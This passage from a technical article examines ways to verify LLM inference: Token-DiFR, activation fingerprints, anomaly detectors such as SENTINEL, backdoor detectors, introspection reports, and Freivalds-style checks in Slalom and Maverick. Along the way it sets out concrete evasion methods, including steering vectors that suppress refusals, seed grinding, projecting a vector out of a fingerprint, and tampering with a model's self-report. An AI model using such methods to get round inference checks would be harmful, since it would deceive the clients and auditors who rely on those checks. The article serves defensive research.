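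These checks help against a small model, which leaves improbable tokens throughout the text, but steering may leave very few. If $v$ suppresses a refusal, the unaltered model would probably assign low probability to the first few words of the answer and much higher probability to the rest, because by then the text already reads like a willing answer. Each of those first few words could also be a legitimate, though unlikely, result of random sampling.

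### Token-DiFR

Random sampling lets a dishonest provider choose between plausible tokens. Fixing the random numbers in advance removes most of this freedom. Many serving programs, including vLLM, sample with the Gumbel-max trick, which adds random noise, multiplied by the temperature, to every token's score and picks the token with the highest total. A shared seed determines the noise, so a verifier can regenerate it.

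The basic score in Token-DiFR, the second method by Karvonen and colleagues, is the margin by which the chosen token's total falls short of the highest total, where each total is the model's score plus an amount set by the seed. Suppose the model gives "yes" a score of 2.0 and "no" a score of 1.5, and that at a temperature of 1 the seed adds 0.1 to "yes" and 0.9 to "no". The totals are 2.1 and 2.4, so an honest provider outputs "no", and the margin is zero. If the provider outputs "yes", the verifier records a margin of 0.3. The provider sends only the text, and the verifier needs only one prefill pass.

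In the tests, over 98% of honest tokens matched the verifier's choice. The table shows the AUC on Qwen3-30B-A3B, counting only thresholds with less than 1% false alarms, when the honest runs came from a mixture of GPU types and set-ups.

| Tokens averaged | Wrong seed | 4-bit model | FP8 cache | Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.792 | 0.537 | 0.499 |
| 300 | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.587 | 0.498 |
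| 1,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.718 | 0.498 |
| 10,000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.498 |

Token-DiFR needs far more tokens than Activation-DiFR to detect quantization, because a matching token gives no direct evidence about the hidden states that produced it. Averaging the margins didn't detect the small temperature change on mixed hardware, but detected it within a few thousand tokens when the verifier used the same GPU type and software as the provider. The two smaller models tested showed almost no difference between matched and mixed hardware.

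Hardware matters even more for detecting a single altered token. With provider and verifier both on an H200, only one honest token in 10,000 had a margin above 0.9 points. With the provider on an A100, one in 1,000 had a margin above 4 points. If an attacker changed a "no" to a "yes" with a margin of 2 points, the change would stand out on matched hardware, but on mixed hardware a typical 1,000-token reply would contain an honest token with an even larger margin.

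A provider that chooses the seed can also tamper without Token-DiFR detecting it. A token with a probability of 5% is sampled for about one seed in 20, so the provider could try seeds until one yields the token it wants. The client should pick the seed, or the system should derive it from a public random number that nobody controls. If the provider also logs its requests, a verifier can audit any of them later, as Karvonen and colleagues point out.

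At temperature zero, sampling adds no noise and needs no seed, so anyone can audit a provider of an open-weight model without the provider's help. In November 2025, Karvonen and colleagues sent 2,000 prompts to each of five companies that host Llama-3.1-8B. Groq's results were close to the BF16 reference, and Silicon Flow's were close to the FP8 version it advertises. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra deviated more. Their deviation doesn't prove cheating, because Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older prompt template, which probably explains much of the difference for those two. A dishonest provider could also pass this audit by behaving correctly only at temperature zero.

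Prime Intellect added reproducible Gumbel noise to TOPLOC v2 as well, so that it also covers sampling.

### A change in the middle of the model

A single dishonest worker has a harder time cheating than a provider that runs every stage. If worker 3 adds $v$ after layer 40 and worker 5 honestly fingerprints the hidden states it computes, the fingerprint reflects whatever remains of $v$ at layer 80. Worker 3 can't replace that fingerprint with one from a clean pass.

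Checking the last layer's hidden state is a good way to protect the output, since the output head computes the token scores from that state alone. If the state matches the reference exactly, the scores for that token are right, regardless of what happened at layer 40. But the match is only approximate, so the verifier has to distinguish what remains of $v$ from rounding noise accumulated over 80 layers.

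TOPLOC may also miss a change to a single token. Its 128 numbers come from 32 tokens, so each token contributes four on average. Even if all four of the altered token's numbers had the wrong exponent, that would be well below the 38 mismatches TOPLOC allows. The altered token also changes the cached keys and values that later tokens use, which may shift those tokens' numbers, but with a small $v$ the changes could easily stay within the thresholds. Activation-DiFR avoids this dilution if the last worker sends a fingerprint for every token.

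Baser and colleagues compared TOPLOC with audits of selected layers, using attacks in which a provider skips a block of layers or replaces it with an approximation that takes less compute. The audits were up to 48% more robust than TOPLOC. Their advantage was greatest against approximations, which probably change the last layer's activations less than skipping does. None of the experiments on these fingerprints tested a steering vector.

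The pipeline could instead take a fingerprint at every stage boundary. If each fingerprint is 32 one-byte numbers, five boundaries take 160 bytes per token, compared with 80 KiB for the full hidden states. The verifier can then look for $v$ right after worker 3 adds it, before later layers obscure it. Worker 4 should compute that fingerprint from the message it receives, because worker 3 could fingerprint $h_3$ and then send $h_3 + v$.

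But fingerprints can't replace the full hidden states for deciding which worker to blame. A verifier can't expand 32 numbers back into 8,192, so it can't recompute stage 3 from the input worker 3 actually received. It can only compare each boundary with an honest run from the start, which can put the blame on an honest worker, as the previous section showed. TOPLOC v2's rule of fining the first worker that doesn't match has the same weakness, unless the validator replays the stages from stored inputs.

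### When to reveal the projection seed

A random projection discards most directions, and anyone who knows the seed can work out which ones. Suppose a hidden state has two numbers and the projection has a single row, $(0.6, 0.8)$. Adding $v = (4, -3)$, which has length 5, to the hidden state changes the fingerprint by $0.6 \times 4 - 0.8 \times 3 = 0$, so comparing fingerprints would not reveal the change.

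In a real model, worker 3 can take any $v$ it likes and subtract the part that the projection would detect, which leaves

$$v' = v - P^{\mathsf T} P v .$$

With 32 rows and hidden states of 8,192 numbers, this typically shortens $v$ by only 0.2%, so $v'$ should steer the model almost as well. Adding $v'$ to $h_3$ leaves its fingerprint unchanged. Fingerprints at later boundaries are harder to evade because the layers in between transform $v'$, but an attacker with the weights can search for a version that has little effect on those fingerprints too. Karvonen and colleagues tested incorrect configurations but not attackers who exploit the projection this way.

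If worker 3 has to choose $v$ before it learns the seed, it can evade the check only by chance. With 32 rows, the probability that the projection shrinks a given difference to less than half its expected length is about 5 in a million.

The workers therefore have to commit to their hidden states before anyone reveals the seed, which they can do with the signed Merkle roots that VeriLLM already uses. When the reply is finished, a new public random number sets the seed. The workers then compute their projections, send them and delete the hidden states, except for any that an auditor asks to see. Before deleting them, each worker has to store 16 MB of hidden states for a 1,000-token reply. Every reply needs a new seed because the previous one is already public.

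If worker 4 checks that its copy of worker 3's output matches the signed root, worker 3 can't commit to $h_3$ but send $h_3 + v$. A provider that runs all five stages can still commit to hidden states from a clean pass over its altered text. Revealing the seed late doesn't prevent that, so the client must also check how the provider chose the tokens.

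## Anomaly checks that need no reference run

An anomaly check lets a verifier test hidden states without running the model on the same prompt, as it would have to do to compare fingerprints. The verifier collects hidden states from honest runs in advance, describes them with a few statistics, and flags any new hidden state that doesn't fit. This shows whether a hidden state resembles those from past honest runs, but it can't show whether the hidden state is correct for the prompt.

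Anomaly checks are fast and take little compute. Worker 4 could check every message from worker 3 before using it, without having the weights of layers 33 to 48, so the checks also work when the weights are secret. But they can only detect tampering that makes a hidden state look unusual.

### Range limits and hardware faults

The simplest check uses the smallest and largest values, $l$ and $u$, that a layer produced in honest runs. If a number $x$ falls outside these limits, the software can raise an alarm or clip $x$ to the nearest limit:

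$$\operatorname{clip}(x) = \min(\max(x, l), u).$$

*FT2* (Sun, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) shows another repair, which replaces the out-of-range number with zero. In the paper's example, a layer's limits are −2 and 6, and a fault has turned a 1 into a 9. Replacing the 9 with zero reduces the error from 8 to 1.

Engineers developed these checks for random hardware faults, such as bits flipped by radiation or aging chips. In *A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction*, Chen, Li and Pattabiraman (2020) injected single-bit errors into the computations of image classifiers. Clipping out-of-range values reduced the share of errors that changed the classification from 14.92% to 0.44%, and added 0.53% more computation on average. Without injected errors, values rarely fell outside the range. In one classifier, only 5 of 50,000 images produced such a value.

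Clipping works well because the most harmful bit flips are also the easiest to detect. The table shows how flipping one bit changes 0.5 in BF16.

| Flipped bit | Result |
|---|---|
| Sign | −0.5 |
| Highest mantissa bit | 0.75 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1 |
| Highest exponent bit | about $1.7 \times 10^{38}$ |

In *RangeGuard*, Ko, Yeon and colleagues (2026) explain that flipping exponent bit $p$ multiplies or divides a number by $2^{2^p}$, while flipping a mantissa bit changes it by at most half. They ran Llama-3.2-1B 100 times with an average of 0.15 flips of the highest exponent bit per run. In one run the accuracy fell to near chance, so a single flip can break the model. Sign and mantissa errors had no significant effect until about one bit in 100,000 was wrong. *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors* (2026) also reports that flips in the low-order bits are almost harmless.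 Some exponent flips produce infinite or invalid values (*Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, 2026), which software can test for directly.

Ko and colleagues also designed a memory system that protects each number's range instead of its exact value. The system stores a short error-correcting code describing these ranges for each block of data. If a fault moves a number into another range, the system replaces it with a typical value from the original range. This kept the Llama model working with one wrong bit in a million, whereas the unprotected model usually collapsed at one in a billion. But worker 3 writes $h_3 + v$ to memory in the normal way, so the system would compute a valid code for the altered state.

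A steering vector is also much harder to detect than an exponent flip. Suppose each number in the hidden state varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and the steering vector $v$ is a tenth as long as the hidden state, spread evenly over all 8,192 numbers. Adding $v$ then moves each number by only 0.1. A 1.3 becomes a 1.4, which is well within any reasonable limit, but together the changes push the state in the attacker's chosen direction.

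### Length, variance and Mahalanobis distance

The verifier could check the vector as a whole. If honest hidden states have an average length $m$ with standard deviation $s$, it might flag any $h$ for which

$$\frac{\big|\,\lVert h \rVert - m\,\big|}{s} > 3 .$$

A variance check does the same with the spread of the numbers within the vector. Both checks detect a worker that sends zeros or greatly enlarged values, but they are weak against steering. If $v$ is a tenth as long as $h$ and at right angles to it, $h + v$ is only 0.5% longer than $h$. Worker 3 can also shrink $h + v$ back to the original length, which hardly weakens the steering because most models rescale hidden states.

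Mahalanobis distance also takes into account which numbers normally rise and fall together. Let $\mu$ be the average honest hidden state and $\Sigma$ the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and how each pair varies together. The squared distance is

$$d^2 = (h-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h-\mu).$$

Suppose a hidden state has two numbers, $x$ and $y$, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and their correlation is 0.8. The formula becomes

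$$d^2 = \frac{x^2 + y^2 - 1.6\,xy}{0.36}.$$

Range and length checks can't distinguish the states $(2, 2)$ and $(2, -2)$, because both have the same length and all their numbers are within two standard deviations of the mean. But $(2, 2)$ has a distance of 2.1 and $(2, -2)$ has a distance of 6.3, because $x$ and $y$ rarely have opposite signs in honest runs.

For hidden states of 8,192 numbers, $\Sigma$ has 67 million entries. Computing the distance takes about that many multiplications per token, which is about half a percent of the work of a stage with 14 billion weights. The verifier needs more than 8,192 honest samples for $\Sigma$ to have an inverse, and many more to estimate it reliably.

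The number of dimensions also makes small changes harder to detect. If honest hidden states followed a normal distribution, $d^2$ would average 8,192 with a standard deviation of 128. Adding an unrelated vector $v$ raises $d^2$ on average by $v^{\mathsf T}\Sigma^{-1}v$, the square of the vector's Mahalanobis length. The vector needs a Mahalanobis length of about 20 to raise $d^2$ by three standard deviations.

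A verifier who knows $v$ and the hidden state to expect for the prompt could do much better. *Steering Awareness* (Fonseca Rivera and Africa, 2025) derives the best possible detector for this case. Under a similar assumption of normal variation, the detector's signal-to-noise ratio equals the Mahalanobis length of $v$, so a length of about 3 would stand out. But a verifier rarely knows which direction an attacker will choose.

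### When tampering looks ordinary

Anomaly checks assume that honest hidden states look normal and altered ones look abnormal, but either assumption can be wrong. In the two-number example, $(-1, -1)$ and $(1, 1)$ have the same Mahalanobis distance of 1.05, so the check can't detect a worker replacing one with the other, even though the swap reverses whatever these numbers represent.

Unusual prompts cause the opposite error. A legitimate request in a rare language or about an obscure topic may produce a state like $(2, -2)$ and trigger a false alarm.

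In the refusal attack, both errors can occur together. Suppose 1% of past requests were harmful. Along the refusal direction, hidden states for harmless requests are centered on 0 and those for harmful requests on 10, with a standard deviation of 1 within each group. Over all requests, the mean is then 0.1 and the standard deviation about 1.4. An honest hidden state for a harmful request is typically 7 standard deviations from the mean, so the verifier flags it. Worker 3 subtracts 10, which typically moves the state to within 0.1 standard deviations of the mean, so the verifier accepts the tampered state.

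A more careful verifier could notice that other parts of the hidden state still indicate a harmful request. But worker 3 subtracts the average difference between the hidden states for harmful and harmless requests, which shifts many of those signs too.

The verifier could also keep separate statistics for each language or topic, which would reduce false alarms and make an out-of-place state easier to spot. But the more specific the expected state is to the individual prompt, the closer the verifier comes to running the model itself.

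### SENTINEL

SENTINEL, a detector by Dolatabadi and colleagues, compares each worker with other workers and with its own recent behavior. They built it for training, where several workers run copies of the same stage on different batches of text. Trusted verifiers between the stages receive every message, and ordinary processors are fast enough to run them.

For each stage, the verifier keeps a moving average of the activations. At step $t$, it updates the average with the mean $\bar h_t$ of the workers' new activations:

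$$m_t = \beta\, m_{t-1} + (1-\beta)\,\bar h_t .$$

With $\beta = 0.9$, an old average of 10 and a new mean of 12 give an updated average of 10.2. The verifier then uses four measures of how far each worker's activations are from the previous average, including the average absolute difference and the share of numbers with the opposite sign.

The verifier sets thresholds from recent honest distances. It flags a worker if its distance differs from the median by at least $k$ times the gap between the 25th and 75th percentiles. For example, if the median is 1, the percentiles are 0.8 and 1.2, and $k$ is 1.5, the verifier flags distances of 1.6 or more and 0.4 or less. It adjusts $k$ to keep false alarms below a target such as 1%.

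A worker that exceeds a threshold a hundredfold is banned immediately, while a worker with smaller violations is banned after the fifth one. If a verifier flags worker 3, verifiers further down the pipeline attribute anomalies in that batch to worker 3's error, so workers 4 and 5 are not blamed.

The table shows results for attacks on activations in Llama-3 models. Between a quarter and three eighths of the workers at each attacked stage were malicious.

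| Attack | Model and workers | Malicious workers caught | Share of flagged workers that were malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random values | 0.6 billion parameters, 128 workers | 100% | 100% |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | same | 100% | 88.9% |
| Added noise | same | 91.7% | 84.6% |
| Added noise | 0.6 billion, 256 workers | 25.6% | 100% |
| Added noise | 1.2 billion, 64 workers | 0% | 0% |
| Values from 100 steps earlier | same | 100% | 37.5% |

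SENTINEL reliably detected workers that sent random values, but it could completely miss added noise in a larger model. In the last row, five of every eight flagged workers were honest. Dolatabadi and colleagues say they hadn't tuned the settings for the larger set-ups.

In tests, SENTINEL also caught every attacking worker that knew the method and kept its own moving average in order to drift gradually toward a target. But this attack was strong enough to ruin the training run if nobody checked, so the result doesn't show that SENTINEL would catch a subtle one.

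Missing a weak attack matters less in training than in inference. Dolatabadi and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, changes below the detection threshold can move the final model only a limited distance from the result of honest training. In their experiments, attacks that were harder to detect generally did less damage. In inference, later honest steps don't correct an altered answer that a client has already received.

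Parts of the design would still be useful for inference. The weights are fixed, so the verifier can compute its averages once from trusted runs. The rule about downstream anomalies also applies. The detector should catch a worker that sends zeros or random numbers to avoid doing its work.

In training, each worker sends activations for a whole batch, so differences between texts partly average out. But during decoding, a message may contain only a single token's hidden state, which varies far more. A 1% false-alarm rate would also be too high, because a 1,000-token reply with five stage outputs per token requires 5,000 checks and would produce about 50 false alarms. Tolerating four violations would reduce wrongful bans, but it would also let worker 3 alter one token without penalty.

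### Detectors built for backdoors

A backdoor is a hidden behavior that an attacker trains into a model and later activates with a trigger, such as a rare word in the prompt. Yi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *BadActs*, look for triggers by their effect on activations. They record the mean $\mu_i$ and standard deviation $\sigma_i$ of each of $N$ activations on clean text. For a new input with activations $r_i$, the score is the share that lie within three standard deviations of the mean:

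$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\,|r_i - \mu_i| \le 3\sigma_i\,\big].$$

If the score is low, the method clips the activations to narrow ranges that preserve accuracy on clean text. Across four datasets and four types of trigger, the score averaged an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.861 for the best of three alternatives. The suggested threshold flags about 20% of clean inputs. That rate is reasonable when a flag only leads to clipping, but not when someone has to investigate each flag.

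Yi and colleagues tested triggered inputs to text classifiers, not activations that someone alters during inference. This score would probably miss a steering vector spread over the whole hidden state more often than a trigger that strongly affects a few activations. If the activations follow a normal distribution, about 22 of 8,192 lie beyond three standard deviations in an honest run. Shifting every activation by 0.1 standard deviations raises the expected number to about 23, but the count typically varies by four or five between runs by chance.

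*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a method that trains a reference model to reproduce the suspect model's activations on ordinary text, then uses the reference model to compute the expected activations for each input. The reference model never learns the hidden behavior, so the two models' activations differ sharply when a trigger appears. The method detected backdoors, topic-specific censorship and other hidden behaviors. But it requires running a second model on every input, and a verifier with enough compute to do that for an open-weight model could run the correct model instead.

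Baser and colleagues tested SVIP, the scheme with small trained networks from the previous section, against tampering with prompts, weights and activations during inference. They designed the changes to alter the answer while leaving the last layer's activations nearly the same. SVIP's detection accuracy was 67%, compared with 96% for their own audits, which recompute parts of selected layers.

### Asking the model

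A model might also detect changes to its own activations. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026; first published by Anthropic in October 2025) tested this by injecting concept vectors into Claude models. To get the vector for a word such as "dust", Lindsey recorded the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activations for other words. Lindsey then told the model that someone might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one.

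At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 reported the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. The production models reported no injections in 100 trials without one, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 3%. The model often failed to report weak injections, and strong ones made it incoherent. Sometimes an injection affected the very answer that denied it, as when the model was injected with "ocean" and replied that it detected nothing and that the ocean remained calm.

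The model also did much worse without an explanation of the experiment. When Lindsey asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the injection. A client worried about tampering could explain the possibility in the prompt, but would still have to ask the model about it.

Later work shows that models often have more information about an injection than their answers reveal. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model a document arguing that AI introspection is possible. The model's detection rate for concepts injected earlier in the context rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while its false alarm rate rose by only 0.6 percentage points. The models in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) raised no false alarms, but they often detected an injection and then named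 the wrong concept.

*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from Gemma3-27B raised detection of injected concepts from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%. The false alarm rate is more relevant to worker 3, which wants to remove the model's tendency to refuse. In the trials without an injected concept, the model had already been altered in that way, but it reported an injection in only 7.3% of them.

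Training can make detection far more reliable. Fonseca Rivera and Africa trained seven models to report injected concepts and tested them on 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5%, up from 7.9% before training, and the weakest detected 43.3%. None of the seven raised false alarms on clean inputs, but in a separate test that varied the injection's position, Gemma 2 9B had a false-alarm rate of 4 to 6%.

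Gemma 2 9B detected over 90% of vectors at twice the normal strength, but almost none below the normal strength. It also missed nearly all vectors that pointed in directions unlike those used in training, even when they were just as long. An attacker who knows how the model was trained could therefore look for a direction that it doesn't detect.

Training also made the models easier to steer. Steering vectors meant to produce a particular wrong answer succeeded 39.6% of the time on the trained Gemma model and 14.1% on the original. The trained Qwen model complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1% before training. A provider that added this training as a defense would make the attack more effective.

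A model's denial of tampering is weak evidence that none occurred. Suppose there is a 1% chance that someone has tampered with a request, and the model reports 20% of tampering cases with no false alarms. A denial then lowers the chance of tampering only to 0.8%.

The attacker can also interfere with the report. Worker 3 processes every token of the report, so it can stop adding $v$ when the client asks about tampering or add another vector that makes the model more likely to answer "no". *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* identifies internal features that promote this default denial, and an attacker with the weights could search for them. A provider that runs every stage can replace the model's answer with a denial.

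## Checks that cost less than the computation

Most of the computation in running a language model is matrix multiplication, and a verifier can check a matrix product with far less arithmetic than it takes to compute one. Unlike an anomaly check, this test shows whether the result is correct for the actual input, and it can detect a tiny change as reliably as a large one.

During prefill, a layer multiplies a matrix $A$ by a weight matrix $B$ to get $C = AB$. Both $A$ and $C$ have one row per token.

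### Checksums

In 1984, Kuang-Hua Huang and Jacob Abraham introduced algorithm-based fault tolerance, which uses checksums to find hardware errors in matrix products. Take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=AB=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $B$ add up to 11 and 15. Multiplying $A$ by the column $(11, 15)$ gives 41 and 93, which are the row totals of $C$. Similarly, the columns of $A$ add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row $(4, 6)$ by $B$ gives 62 and 72, which are the column totals of $C$.

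If a fault turns the 50 into a 53, the second row and the second column both come out 3 too high. The error must be where they cross, so the software can subtract 3 there and continue. A random fault is very unlikely to leave every total unchanged.

An attacker can arrange exactly that. If the verifier checks only row totals, a worker can raise the 19 to 20 and lower the 22 to 21. To pass the column check too, it makes the opposite changes in the second row and returns

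$$C'=\begin{pmatrix}20&21\\42&51\end{pmatrix}.$$

All four numbers are wrong, but the totals are still 41, 93, 62 and 72.

Worker 3 could get its steering vector $v$ past a row check by subtracting the average of the vector's 8,192 entries from each entry, which makes the entries add up to zero. This should usually weaken the steering very little.

### Freivalds' test

In 1977, Rūsiņš Freivalds published a test that uses randomly weighted row totals. To check a claimed product $C = AB$, the verifier draws a column of random numbers $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$. It computes $Br$ first and then multiplies $A$ by the result, so it never multiplies $A$ by $B$. Checking ordinary row totals is the special case in which every number in $r$ is 1.

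Suppose the verifier draws $r = (1, 3)$ in the example above. Then $Br$ is $(23, 31)$ and $A(Br)$ is $(85, 193)$. For the correct $C$, $Cr$ is also $(85, 193)$, but $C'r$ is $(83, 195)$, so the altered $C'$ fails the check.

To see how often a wrong product can pass, let all arithmetic be modulo a prime $p$, and let the verifier draw each number in $r$ independently from a set $S$ of different values, all equally likely. If $C$ is correct, it always passes. If it is wrong, the matrix $D = AB - C$ has at least one nonzero entry, say $d_{ij}$. The test passes only if $Dr = 0$, and row $i$ of this condition is

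$$d_{i1}r_1 + d_{i2}r_2 + \dots + d_{in}r_n = 0 .$$

Imagine that the verifier draws $r_j$ last. Everything else in the equation is already fixed, so only one value of $r_j$ satisfies it:

$$r_j = -\,d_{ij}^{-1}\sum_{k\ne j} d_{ik}r_k \pmod p .$$

The verifier draws that value with probability at most $1/|S|$, where $|S|$ is the number of values in $S$. Therefore

$$\Pr[\text{a wrong } C \text{ passes}] \le \frac{1}{|S|}.$$

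Repeating the test $k$ times with fresh random numbers lowers the bound to $1/|S|^k$. If $S$ contains a million values, a wrong product passes two tests with probability at most one in a trillion.

The bound doesn't depend on how many numbers the worker changed or by how much, so altering one number by the smallest possible step is as risky for the worker as returning the output of a different model. Unlike tests that average over many tokens, this test doesn't favor a careful attacker.

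The verifier must keep $r$ hidden until the worker has committed to $C$. Otherwise the worker can choose a change with $Dr = 0$, just as it can evade a random projection whose seed it knows.

The savings are large for long prompts. For a prompt of 4,096 tokens and a weight matrix of 8,192 by 8,192 numbers, the multiplications are:

| Step | Multiplications |
|---|---|
| Compute $AB$ | $2.7 \times 10^{11}$ |
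| Compute $Br$ | $6.7 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Multiply $A$ by $Br$ | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ |
| Compute $Cr$ | $3.4 \times 10^{7}$ |

The last three rows add up to $1.3 \times 10^8$, so checking takes 2,048 times fewer multiplications than computing.

But between matrix products, a stage also rescales vectors, applies nonlinear functions and adds residual connections. The verifier has to do these steps itself, because worker 3 could otherwise compute every product correctly and add $v$ afterwards. The verifier therefore needs the output of every product inside the stage, not only $h_3$. The sumcheck protocol, which the next section explains, can reduce the amount of data sent but requires more computation from the worker.

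### Checking one token at a time

During decoding, $A$ has only one row, so computing the product takes 67 million multiplications. Computing $Br$ takes just as many, so the verifier might as well compute the product itself.

*Slalom* (Tramèr and Boneh, 2018) avoids this by computing $Br$ in advance. The weights don't change between requests, so the verifier does this only once per matrix. Each check then takes 16,384 multiplications, 4,096 times fewer than the product. The verifier can also delete the weights, since it only needs $r$ and $Br$.

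The verifier now has to keep $r$ secret for as long as $r$ is in use. Tramèr and Boneh show that using the same $r$ for $n$ checks raises the probability of missing an error at most $n$-fold. With two repetitions and a million possible values, that probability is at most one in a million even after a million checks. As with a message authentication code, though, a passed check is evidence only to someone who trusts the holder of the secret.

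The verifier can also wait for the whole reply. During a 1,000-token reply, each weight matrix receives 1,000 inputs and produces 1,000 outputs. The verifier multiplies each input by a separate random number and adds up the results, then combines the outputs in the same way, using the same random numbers. It then multiplies the combined input by $B$ and compares the result with the combined output. This takes about 84 million multiplications instead of 67 billion and needs no long-term secret. However, the client may have read the reply before the check is finished.

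### Rounding

The proof above requires exact arithmetic. In floating point, $A(Br)$ and $Cr$ differ slightly even if the worker is honest, so the verifier needs a tolerance, and detection again depends on the size of the change.

Suppose every number in $r$ is randomly 1 or −1, and rounding leaves an error of about $\varepsilon$ in each of the 8,192 numbers in a row of $C$. The test reduces the row to a single number, in which these errors partly cancel and typically add up to about $90\varepsilon$. If an attacker changes one number in the row by $30\varepsilon$, the result shifts by only a third of the usual rounding error. The test can't reliably detect shifts smaller than that error.

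Tramèr and Boneh therefore convert the model to integers. They multiply weights and inputs by 256 and round, so that 0.3 becomes 77, and then calculate modulo the prime $2^{24}-3$. This prime is large enough that no value in their models wraps around. Every machine gets the same result, whatever order it adds the numbers in. The conversion lowered the accuracy of their image classifiers by less than 0.5%.

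The specification then has to name this integer version of the model. A provider that faithfully ran the original in BF16 would fail the check.

### Slalom

Slalom was an early hybrid of trusted and untrusted hardware for neural networks. The trusted part was an Intel SGX enclave, a trusted execution environment that even the machine's owner shouldn't be able to tamper with (a later section covers these). It was slow and had only 128 MB of protected memory. The GPU next to it was fast, but the owner controlled it. For each layer, the two divided the work as follows:

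1. The enclave sends the layer's input to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies it by the weights and returns the result.
3. The enclave runs Freivalds' test twice, using secret random vectors whose entries have about a million possible values.
4. If the result passes, the enclave applies the nonlinear step and obtains the next layer's input.

In a 50-layer network, a wrong result from the GPU has less than a 1 in 22 billion chance of being accepted. The enclave does little of the work, since nonlinear steps made up about 1.5% of the computation in VGG16, an image classifier. Storing vectors in place of weights also reduced that model's memory use from 550 MB to 36 MB. Across the models Tramèr and Boneh tested, Slalom was 6 to 20 times as fast as running everything in the enclave.

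Slalom can also hide the input from the GPU. Suppose the input is $(1, 2)$ and the weight matrix is $B$ from the earlier example. The enclave adds a random mask, say $(10, 20)$, and sends $(11, 22)$. The GPU returns $(209, 242)$. The enclave has already computed the mask's product with $B$, $(190, 220)$, and subtracts it to get $(19, 22)$, the correct product for the original input.

With this masking, Slalom was still 4 to 11 times as fast as the enclave alone. That figure excludes the time spent preparing the masks. Each mask is safe to use only once, and computing its product takes as much work as computing the product it protects. The enclave still has to do this work, but can do it when demand is low.

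### What has replaced Slalom

Tramèr and Boneh expected trusted hardware to remain at least ten times less efficient than the best untrusted hardware. That is no longer a good assumption, because some GPUs can now serve as trusted execution environments. A provider can run the whole model inside one, so it doesn't need to check results from untrusted hardware.

The hybrid design still has other uses. *SLIP-SEC* (Jain, Lokam and colleagues, 2025) splits weight matrices into parts and combines masking with random checks, so that a model's owner can use an untrusted machine without revealing the weights. *Maverick* (Merbaum, Raeisi and colleagues, 2026) uses the client's own computer as the trusted part.

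In Maverick's verification-only mode, the server runs the model and sends the client the output of every product along with each token. The client redoes all the other steps, including attention, and checks the products with a random test. It also checks that each token has the highest score. If worker 3 inserts $v$ into a product, the random test almost certainly fails, and if it inserts $v$ between products, the next product won't match the input that the client computed.

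The client and server must get identical bits in the steps they both perform, although one may be a laptop and the other a data center GPU. Merbaum and colleagues build these steps entirely from addition, subtraction, multiplication, division and square roots, which the IEEE-754 standard requires every machine to round the same way, and they fix the order of operations. Like Slalom, Maverick computes the products in integers. Using integers changed perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, by at most 0.2%.

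The table shows generation speeds in tokens per second over a connection of 1 gigabit per second.

| Client | Qwen3-32B | Llama 4 (400 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|
| Laptop without a separate GPU | 8 | 7–15 |
| Desktop with a 16 GB GPU | 18 | 24–33 |

Neither computer has enough memory for Qwen3-32B. The laptop took close to an hour to generate a 128-token reply when running it locally. With Maverick, the laptop stores only 1.65 GB for Qwen3-32B and 3.3 GB for Llama 4, whose weights take up about 400 GB. Llama 4 can be faster than the much smaller Qwen3-32B because it uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the server sends less data.

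The laptop can check a token of Qwen3-32B in 8.5 milliseconds. The connection is the bottleneck, because the server has to send 13.8 MB per token. At 100 megabits per second, the laptop would get less than one token per second. It also needs the outputs for every prompt token, so a 1,000-token prompt means downloading about 14 GB, which takes almost two minutes even on the fast connection. The desktop avoids this download by processing the prompt itself, using a copy of the weights on its disk.

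Merbaum and colleagues also found a way to check single tokens without reading all the weights to prepare each new secret. They use an error-correcting code, which expands the output into a longer list. If even one output number is wrong, at least half of the list changes. A random combination of 31 entries then misses the error with a probability of about one in a billion, and repeating the test reduces this further. By comparison, recomputing 31 of the 8,192 output numbers at random would find a single wrong number only 0.4% of the time.

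The client needs an expanded version of the weights to compute the correct values of those entries. Anyone can derive this version from the public weights, so the client doesn't have to trust whoever prepared it. For Qwen3-32B, drawing new secret challenges took the desktop about 1.5 seconds, compared with over 7 seconds for the method that reads all the weights. But the expanded weights take up 256 GB, eight times as much as the original weights. A client that reuses its challenges doesn't need to store the expanded weights.

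The original arrangement of a trusted processor with a faster helper still applies in data centers, where trusted GPUs may be scarce. In a test with Qwen2.5-72B, one trusted GPU used Maverick to send masked products to one untrusted GPU and generated 18 to 22 tokens per second. MOSAIC, another 2026 system, generated 1.8 tokens per second with three untrusted GPUs. The comparison isn't quite even, because Maverick prepared its masks in advance and MOSAIC also hides the weights, though only Maverick checks the results.

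### Hiding a test inside a private request

A provider that can't read a request also can't tell which parts of it are a test. Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, build a check on this idea. One way to keep the request private is secure multi-party computation, in which several parties each hold part of the data and none of them can read it alone. The check works as follows:

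1. The user picks three "sentinel" tokens from a public list. A trusted party has already computed the model's correct scores for them.
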